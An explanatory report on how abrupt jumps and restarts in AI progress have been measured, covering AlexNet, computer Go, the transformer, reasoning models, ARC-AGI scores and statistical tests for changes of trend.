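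Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built that network, now known as AlexNet, at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. AlexNet learns its features from the images. Its first layer slides 96 small filters across each image, and each filter responds to a particular pattern wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses to detect more complex patterns.

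Reusing each filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so all 96 filters together need about 35,000 weights. A single unit connected to every pixel of the 224 by 224 image would need about 150,000.

AlexNet had 60 million weights, and training it took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games. It used a simpler response function, which made units learn several times faster, and "dropout", which switches off half the units in some layers at random during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Spreading a larger network over two processors reduced top-5 error by 1.2 points, and balancing the responses of neighbouring filters reduced it by another 1.2. No single refinement came close to accounting for AlexNet's lead of almost ten points over the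 runner-up.

The basic approach dated from the 1980s, when several groups discovered that backpropagation could train networks with multiple layers. Deep networks worked poorly, however, and many researchers gave up on them. Krizhevsky and his colleagues concluded that these networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power. By 2012 ImageNet supplied the data, and the games industry had paid for much of the development of the graphics chips that provided the computing power. This restart resembles the stalls Ayres described, which end when an advance in another field removes a barrier.

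Most vision researchers had thought that a vision system needed careful design by someone who understood the task. A leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network would offer no insight into such design. Opinion then changed quickly. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep networks.

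### Why AlexNet was not a robust jump

Despite this reversal, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of the previous trend. The result depends on how the error rate is expressed. Cutting it from 50 to 49 percent is probably easier than cutting it from 2 to 1, so a straight line through the raw percentages describes progress poorly. AI Impacts therefore also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate. The reciprocal is proportional to the number of pictures a program labels per mistake.

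| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 4 years |
| Pictures per mistake | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 6 years |

The raw error rate fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points the following year, which would have taken 3.9 years at that rate. Since the trend already predicted one year of progress, AlexNet put the field about three years ahead of it.

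AI Impacts counted only jumps that were at least ten years ahead of the trend. AlexNet could not have qualified on the raw error rate, because even a program that made no mistakes would have been only 9.8 years ahead. On the other two measures, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of about 10 or 13 percent to qualify.

The trend was also very uncertain, since it was based on one year's improvement. If the best error rate had fallen by half a percentage point between 2010 and 2011, AlexNet's gain over the 2011 winner would have counted as a jump of about 18 years. Grace calls a jump robust only if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend, and two data points allow many continuations. Her project examined only one other trend in AI, chess, where progress was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out in 2008.

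The field still has good reasons to treat AlexNet as a turning point, because progress sped up. The best error rate fell by an average of 40 percent a year from 2012 to 2015, compared with 9 percent in the year before AlexNet. By 2015 it was below the 5.1 percent that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives for the better of two human annotators. Deep networks soon improved other vision tasks too, which the contest's error rate did not measure. A count of the tasks one method could learn might have shown a much larger jump, but nobody was keeping one.

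### Computer Go

Programmers had failed for decades to write a strong program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones, so the handicap a program needs against a professional is a convenient measure of its strength. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a 29-stone handicap and still won.

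Chess programs look several moves ahead and then score each position, largely by counting pieces. This works badly in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. Counting stones is also a poor way to judge who is winning. Go programs therefore relied on rules written by experts, but these rules often conflicted or missed something important.

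In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone used random games, called playouts, to judge positions. From a given position, the program plays random moves until the game ends and records the winner. One playout reveals almost nothing, but the average of thousands gives a rough estimate of who is ahead. The program grows a tree of possible moves and spends more playouts on the promising ones. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for choosing among them in the same year:

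score = wins / trials + c × √(ln(total trials) / trials)

The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose c is 1, one move has won 60 of 100 playouts and another has won 5 of 10. The first move scores 0.82 and the second 1.19, so the program tries the second again. This method improves steadily with more computing time, unlike a list of expert rules.

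Playouts quickly brought programs within reach of professionals.

| Date | Program and opponent | Handicap in a game the program won |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo against Myungwan Kim | 9 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen against Masaki Takemiya | 4 stones |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone against Norimoto Yoda | 4 stones |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | None |

Progress in computer Go seemed to slow after 2012, until DeepMind's AlphaGo added deep networks to tree search. One network learned to suggest likely moves from 30 million positions in games between strong players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Its suggestions let the search ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position. Another network learned to estimate the winner directly from the position. Both were convolutional networks like AlexNet, so the restart in Go used methods from the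 earlier restart in image recognition.

DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) reports that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other leading programs. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015, and later beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

The size of this jump depends on which trend one extends. Handicaps fell by about 1.4 stones a year between the 2008 and 2012 games, and at that rate they would have reached zero in early 2015, a year before the match with Lee. Including the 2014 game lowers the average to 0.9 stones a year and moves the date to late 2018, which puts AlphaGo about two and a half years ahead of the trend. A few games against different opponents aren't enough to show which trend is right, and a handicap of zero doesn't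 measure how far a program has passed the best human.

Expert forecasts were much less accurate than either line. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Coulom, whose work had begun the first restart, guessed in 2014 that it would take another ten years. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

In December 2014, after Coulom's guess of ten years, researchers including Sutskever and DeepMind's David Silver published a paper showing that a deep network could match a strong tree-search program without searching. Combining such a network with tree search was an obvious next step, so a forecaster who read the paper had reason to shorten Coulom's estimate.

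### The transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design, in June 2017. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) treats both the transformer and AlexNet as transitions between eras, but doesn't measure the size of either transition. The transformer was first tested on machine translation, where the record shows no stall.

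Translation researchers scored systems from 0 to 100 with a metric called BLEU, which compares short word sequences in machine and human translations. The table shows leading English-to-German scores on a 2014 test.

| Year | System | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Phrase-based statistical system | 20.7 |
| 2015 | Group of recurrent networks | 23.0 |
| 2016 | Google's group of recurrent networks | 26.3 |
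| May 2017 | Facebook's group of convolutional networks | 26.4 |
| June 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 |

Scores had risen by almost two points a year since 2014, so the transformer's two-point lead equaled about one year of progress.

The more important change was in how the network learned. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and updates an internal summary after each word. It can't process the 500th word until it has finished the first 499, so most of a large computer's processors would sit idle. Information from early words also has to be retained through hundreds of updates.

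A transformer connects every word directly to every other through an operation called attention. For each word, the network computes a query, which represents what to look for, and compares it with a key for each of the other words. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 100 percent. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, they receive weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. The network then uses these weights to average the information the words carry. In the usual notation,

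attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and information for all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. During training, a computer can do these calculations for all words at once. But 500 words require 250,000 comparisons, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number.

The transformer greatly reduced the computation needed to train a translation model of a given quality. Google's *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reported that a small transformer scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation after about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations of training. Facebook's ensemble of convolutional networks had used about 23 times as many and scored lower.

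The transformer therefore removed a constraint on scale before that constraint caused a visible stall in translation. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence of what might have happened without it when they compared transformers with recurrent networks at predicting text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The recurrent networks did about as well near the start of a passage but stopped benefiting from extra context after fewer than 100 words or word fragments, while transformers kept improving. Transformers grew from 213 million weights in the largest network in the 2017 paper to 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

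Attention may not have been essential. Researchers have since designed recurrent networks that can train in parallel, and one of them, Mamba, matched transformers of similar size in 2023, at sizes up to about three billion weights. Parallel training may have mattered more than attention's method of comparing words.

There was no expert consensus that translation had reached a limit. When Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, the median forecast was that machines would translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, which implies that the researchers expected steady progress. The Google team planned to try its design on images, audio and video, but did not predict in its paper that making the network hundreds of times larger would produce a general-purpose language system.

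### The plateau debate of 2024

After GPT-3, developers improved language models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word or word fragment. Kaplan and colleagues had found that its prediction error was proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore reduces the error by 11 percent, and a further 11 percent reduction requires another tenfold increase. When error is plotted against computing power, the curve flattens even if this relationship continues to hold.

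In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "there is no wall". Neither side offered evidence that outsiders could check. Much of the reporting relied on unnamed employees, and Altman was raising money for larger computers.

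A possible restart was already public. In September 2024 OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely, according to each attempt's advantage:

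advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a pre-trained model that sometimes succeeds.

The gains were large on tests with checkable answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of problems in a demanding American school mathematics competition, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise the score of its own pre-trained model on the same competition from 15.6 to 71 percent.

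Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, interpret the record as two successive S-curves. In their account, gains from pre-training levelled off because further scaling cost too much, and reasoning training then started a second wave. They multiply the two contributions instead of adding them, because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. This fits the way DeepSeek's method works. But they built the two waves into their model before fitting it to data on 15 AI systems, so the fit can't show that reasoning caused the later gains. The timing also fits their account less well, since other researchers date an acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, to about April 2024, five months before o1.

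### ARC-AGI

Scores on ARC-AGI, a test that the software engineer François Chollet introduced in 2019, are the clearest example of a stall followed by a rapid rise. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find many of these puzzles easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, keeps some of them secret.

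Its successors follow the same idea. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder grids. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions, and the score depends partly on how few actions the player needs. A harness is the software that connects a model to such a test, for example by controlling what information the model keeps between moves.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
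|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 1 | September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 172 times the computing power | 87.5% |
| 1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| 2 | April 2025 | o3, as released | 3% |
| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
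| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation treats the Standard result as the fair comparison with other companies' models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. Anyone who compared 30.2 percent in July with 99.9 percent in September would mistake a change of software for two months of progress in models.

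The near-zero scores in those years are for OpenAI's language models when asked directly for an answer. A program that searched through combinations of simple grid operations had solved about 20 percent of the original puzzles by 2020, and specialised systems passed 50 percent in the foundation's 2024 contest. The best score by any method was therefore rising before o3.

Chollet had doubted that language models could do well on his test simply by getting larger, and he was right that size alone would bring little progress. But the foundation launched its million-dollar prize in June 2024 believing that progress towards general intelligence had stalled, and six months later o3 achieved a result that Chollet called "a surprising and important step-function increase".

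### Three explanations for the rise

Reinforcement learning on long reasoning combined two existing methods, although one explanation of the restart treats it as a new principle. The best evidence for that explanation is the DeepSeek experiment, in which the score rose more than fourfold without any further pre-training. But AlphaGo had already used reinforcement learning, and researchers had been asking language models to reason step by step since 2022. Like the components of AlexNet, the two methods became much more powerful in combination and at scale.

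Another explanation is that the models use more computing power per answer. The o3 preview made six attempts at each puzzle in its cheaper setting and 1,024 in the more expensive one, which raised its score by 12 points. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This raised its score from 5 percent to over 40 percent without any new training.

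Computing power per answer can't be the whole explanation, because later models scored higher for less money. The foundation first put the cost of o3's cheaper setting at about $20 a puzzle and later at about $200. Fourteen months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent at 52 cents a puzzle. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 40 or 400, depending on the estimate for o3. Chip prices did not fall by even the smaller factor in that time, so most of the saving must have come from better models and software or from lower profit margins.

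The remaining explanation is that companies trained their models for the test. OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained the o3 preview on 75 percent of the public practice puzzles. The version it released in April 2025 scored only 53 percent on the first test at its medium setting and 3 percent on the second, though it used less computing power than the preview. In late 2025 the foundation noticed that a Gemini model correctly used ARC's colour numbering in its reasoning, although neither ARC nor the colours appeared in the question. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

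Keeping test puzzles secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but practice on thousands of similar puzzles can still raise a score without making a model much better at unfamiliar problems. A new kind of test should reveal whether this has happened. Leading models had scored over 75 percent on the previous version of ARC-AGI, but the best model started at 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that drop reflects a harder task, since exploring a game requires skills that a grid puzzle doesn't.

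The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent took less than six months. Companies could study the public games during that time, so this rise doesn't settle the question either. A better test would use a new format that the models' developers had not seen before training ended, with the same harness and the same spending per problem for every model.

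## How a change of trend is detected

A sudden jump, such as the one in language models' ARC-AGI scores in late 2024, is obvious without a statistical test. A change of slope is harder to recognise, because any series of measurements has periods that look faster than the rest. To decide whether the trend has changed or the variation is just noise, analysts compare how well one straight line and two straight lines fit the same data.

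### One line or two

Suppose a technology scores 10, 13, 13, 16, 18, 21, 26, 29, 34 and 37 in ten successive years. It gains an average of 2 units a year from year 1 to year 5, and 4 units a year from year 6 to year 10. The straight line that best fits all ten scores rises by 3.0 units a year. The line is below the scores at both ends and above them in the middle, as it would be if progress had sped up.

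The analyst measures how badly a line fits by squaring each point's vertical distance from it and adding up the squares. This total, the residual sum of squares (RSS), is 25.4 for the single line. If the analyst instead fits one line to years 1–5, which rises by 1.9 units a year, and another to years 6–10, which rises by 4.0, their combined RSS is 3.1.

Two lines never fit worse than one, because they have twice as many coefficients to adjust. The economist Gregory Chow proposed a test in 1960 that allows for this:

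F = [(RSS1 − RSS2) / 2] / [RSS2 / (n − 4)]

RSS1 is the residual sum of squares for the single line, RSS2 is the same quantity for the two lines, and n is the number of data points. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the remaining noise. F is usually near 1 if there is no break, and here it is 21.6.

Suppose there is no break, the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the analyst chose the date before seeing the data. The probability of getting an F at least this large is then

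p = [1 + 2F / (n − 4)]^(−(n − 4) / 2)

which comes to 0.18 percent.

Separate lines can start at different levels, so they can represent a jump as well as a change of slope. Many analysts instead use a piecewise linear model whose two segments must meet at a hinge:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The slope is b before the breakpoint T and b + c after it. In the example, the separate lines are at 18.8 and 19.4 halfway between years 5 and 6. They almost meet, so the slope changes with hardly any jump.

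### Searching for the date

Analysts rarely know the date of a break in advance, so they usually try every date that leaves enough points on each side and choose the one with the highest F. With at least three points on each side, the example has five candidate dates.

| Last year of the first line | RSS of the two lines | F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 21.6 |
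| 6 | 3.5 | 18.7 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 4.6 |

Testing five dates can make a false alarm up to five times as likely as testing one, because any of the five could produce a high F by chance. The peak of 21.6 remains significant after correcting for this, since five times 0.18 percent is only 0.9 percent. A peak of 6 would not be significant, because the probability of an F that high arising by chance is 3.7 percent at a date chosen in advance but up to 18.5 percent for the highest of five.

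Multiplying the p-value by the number of dates tested overcorrects, because tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data. A bootstrap gives a better estimate. The analyst fits a single line to the real data, then draws at random from the errors and adds them back to the line. This produces an artificial series with similar noise but no break. The analyst runs the whole scan on it, records the highest F, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. If the highest F is at least as large as the real one in 12 percent of the artificial series, p is 0.12.

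This correction is less reliable if good or bad years tend to come in runs. Drawing errors at random removes those runs, so wobbles last longer in the real data than in the artificial data, and the test finds too many breaks.

Even a clear break can have an uncertain date. In the example, F is almost as high for a break after year 4 or year 6 as for one after year 5. Detecting a break also takes time. With data up to year 8, the highest F is 8.0. If there were no break, the probability of an F at least this high would be 4 percent when testing a single date and up to 12 percent when taking the highest of three. The more cautious estimate, which allows for all three dates, does not fall below 5 percent until year 9, about four years after the slope changed.

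### One scale from 38 benchmarks

A scan needs a long series, but AI benchmarks often reach their maximum within a few years. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore joined many short series together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that

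score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests. The calculation ignores release dates, so it does not build in any particular trend.

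On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 index points.

To test whether their method could detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmarks and models with known capabilities. In some simulations, progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. They estimated capabilities from the simulated scores, fitted a piecewise linear model to the frontier and flagged an acceleration if the slope had increased by more than a chosen factor.

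When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. It detected larger accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise mattered much more, since increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38 percent of histories with no acceleration, with the rate ranging from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If progress really accelerated in one of every ten periods an analyst checked, and the method caught every case, only 23 percent of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

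On the real data, the best breakpoint was April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below the threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. The ratio is very uncertain, however, so the small shortfall means little. Adding sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

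Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date to 17 successive record scores on the index, testing 5,000 possible dates. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 1.3 to 3.1, which includes both a modest acceleration and a tripling.

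They compared the models with AIC and BIC, two measures that penalise extra coefficients. Lower values are better, and the hinge reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. When they resampled the 17 records, the hinge had the lower AIC 90 percent of the time and the lower BIC about 80 percent. This resampling shows how much the result depends on individual records. The bootstrap described above used artificial series without a break to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a result.

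The faster rate has lasted. In Epoch AI's figures to September 2026, the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

### A break before the first reasoning model

The estimated breakpoint comes five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model, although reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the acceleration. The hinge may account for the difference, because its segments have to meet and so it can't represent a jump. If progress jumps and then continues at a steeper slope, the hinge has to bend before the jump to reach the higher level.

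A simple calculation shows that the effect could be large enough. Suppose the frontier rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, then jumped by 3.4 points and began rising by 14 points a year. If the new line is extended backwards, the gap between it and the old line narrows by 8 points a year, so the two cross about five months earlier, in April.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. Its analysts compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and scoring it on data from the following six months. They used four metrics, including the index and the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes people.

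Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four metrics. Reasoning models showed a jump and a slope two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the tests can't establish that progress changed on a particular date. A model with one breakpoint would place a break somewhere even if progress sped up gradually. Epoch AI's summary of the Rosetta Stone work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than the paper's single breakpoint.

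Estimates of the date also differ for METR's data. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024, but *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the hinge in February or March 2024. Its author repeatedly removed a fifth of the data points and refitted the model. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May, and almost none fell after mid-May. These dates all come from fitting a hinge, so if there was actually a jump, most of them would be too early for the same reason.

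Training methods may also have changed before reasoning models appeared. Several non-reasoning models already lie on the faster trend, and commenters on the post suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, owed its programming ability to reinforcement learning. Another post, *METR Time Horizons*, interprets the 80 percent version of METR's metric as a stall after GPT-4, a rapid catch-up, and then a return to the earlier slope after o3. A trend line with only one breakpoint would show this temporary catch-up as a lasting change.

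### Two measures, one clear break

The same experiments can show a break in trend on one metric and no clear break on another. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design machine-learning experiments. A model proposed an experiment, a separate AI programmer ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The models were compared with the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight tasks.

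The compute multiplier measures speed. If an expert reaches a given score after 40 hours on a graphics processor and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier measures the final result, regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same scan on both, using the logarithms of the multipliers for 17 frontier models. They considered every release date with at least three models on each side and ran the bootstrap on 3,000 artificial series.

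| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Highest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Date of highest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Bootstrap p | under 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months, then 3.0 | 14.6 months throughout |

For the performance multiplier, which has data on 17 models, the probability of an F of 7.2 would be only 0.8 percent under the standard formula if the date had been chosen in advance. The bootstrap, which accounts for the search for a date and does not assume normally distributed errors, gives a probability of 12 percent.

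The two results are compatible. A model's score usually rises more slowly late in a run, so a slightly better model can match the expert's final score much sooner. Opus 5.5 ended only 14 percent above the expert standard but reached that standard in less than half the computing time. A laboratory short of processors would care about the faster growth in the compute multiplier, while one that wanted the best possible result would see much less change.

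A p-value of 0.12 also does not rule out a break in the performance multiplier. Its doubling time is estimated at anywhere from 8.4 to 29.8 months, so the test could easily miss a moderate acceleration.

The break in the compute multiplier held up when Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method. It appeared in at least 91 percent of resamples under every variation except leaving out the two newest models, which lowered the share to 82 percent. The date of the break was less stable, falling on 11 December in only 48 percent of resamples and on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20 percent. These results rest on eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks.

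### What can fake or hide a restart

A test with a minimum and a maximum score can make steady progress look like a restart. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3 in the Rosetta Stone formula, and the best model's capability rises by 0.5 every year.

| Year | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 18.2% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 81.8% |
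| 5 | 3.0 | 95.3% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 98.9% |

Someone who saw only the scores would describe a stall, a restart and another stall. The ceiling can also hide a real acceleration. Doubling the last year's rise in capability from 0.5 to 1.0 would lift the score only from 98.9 to 99.8 percent.

Changes in test conditions can have a similar effect, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Developers may also train for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies publish their scores with benchmarks on which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance.

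WeirdML, the fourth metric in Epoch AI's 2026 study, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts to submit working code and could not use outside tools, conditions that recent training had not emphasised. The other three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during training. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index suggests. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study might have missed a real acceleration there.

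The newest results are the least informative about slope. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for tasks completed half the time, but well within the margin of error. For tasks completed 80 percent of the time, it was on the trend or slightly below. Estimates also depend on which models are included. According to Globaia, METR's November 2026 estimate of acceleration at Anthropic was higher than the company's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

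Release schedules can also distort the frontier. If companies publish small improvements every month instead of saving them for one annual model, the record rises sooner even if the laboratories aren't working any faster. Epoch AI's analysts repeated their 2026 tests with a smooth line between successive records to reduce this effect, and their main conclusions held.

Finally, whether a break appears can depend on whether the vertical scale is linear or logarithmic. Steady percentage growth always looks like acceleration on a linear scale, and a logarithmic scale makes a steady gain in units look like a slowdown. The invented technology at the start of this section gains twice as many units a year after year 5, but its percentage growth hardly changes, from about 16 percent a year before the break to 15 percent after it. If the analyst scans the logarithms of the same ten numbers, the highest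 F falls from 21.6 to 1.1 and the break disappears.

Analysts take logarithms of METR's time horizons, so a break in the trend means that the horizon has started doubling more quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no comparable natural unit. The size of a point depends on the curve that Ho and colleagues assumed to relate capability to benchmark score, and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fitted their data about equally well. Progress that is "twice as fast" on the index therefore adds twice as many points a year, but what models can do may not be improving twice as fast.

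## How often jumps occur, and stalls that never ended

A breakpoint test can show that one trend has changed, but a forecaster also needs a base rate, which is how often such changes have occurred in a reference set of past cases. AI Impacts made the largest attempt to find one for jumps, and its figures for the Atlantic flight, the ballistic missile, nuclear weapons and superconductors come from that work. About half of the trends it examined contained a jump, but the researchers had gone looking for jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably much lower. They did not try to estimate how often a stalled technology restarts.

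### Counting jumps

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes research that AI Impacts did from 2015 to 2019. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of advances that might have been abrupt. Their sources included questions posted on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and Google Images searches for graphs with sudden rises. For each suggestion, they looked for a metric that the advance should have affected, then for historical data on it. They set many aside for lack of data, and about fifty remain unexamined or unfinished.

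The researchers measured each jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the old rate, minus the years it actually took. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. They counted every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large.

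Estimating the old rate depends partly on judgement. The researchers treated past progress as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they chose which stretch of history to average over. They kept the old trend after one jump but usually started a new one after two in a row.

A researcher then judged whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear departure from an established trend. Argon flashes, an intense light source from 1943, were about 1,000 years ahead of the previous trend in light intensity. This jump did not count as robust because the earlier record was too sparse to show what the trend was.

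Sixty-three events qualified as jumps. Ten were large and robust, five were robust but represented only ten to a hundred years of progress, and the other 48 occurred on trends too short, noisy or irregular to judge clearly. Besides the flight, the missile, the bomb and the 93 K superconductor, the ten large jumps are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War. The five smaller ones include the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa.

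One event can cause jumps on several metrics, so the 63 events produced 88 jumps.

| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Grace gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her 2020 update and 38 at the end. The project's main page has 38, and the percentages are based on that number.

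Large robust jumps look much rarer when AI Impacts counts them by year. The average trend had one per thousand years. That average includes trends that begin thousands of years ago and have only a handful of records, so it probably understates the rate for modern technologies. Counted by record, 1.4 percent of new data points were large robust jumps, but they accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

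### Selection, and the choice of metric

AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Choosing this way can greatly inflate the share of trends with jumps. Suppose 10 out of 100 technologies have jumped, and people nominate 8 of those but only 4 of the other 90. Two-thirds of the nominated technologies will have jumped, compared with a tenth of all 100. Nobody knows how strong this effect was in the AI Impacts sample, so the 32 percent cannot be corrected for it.

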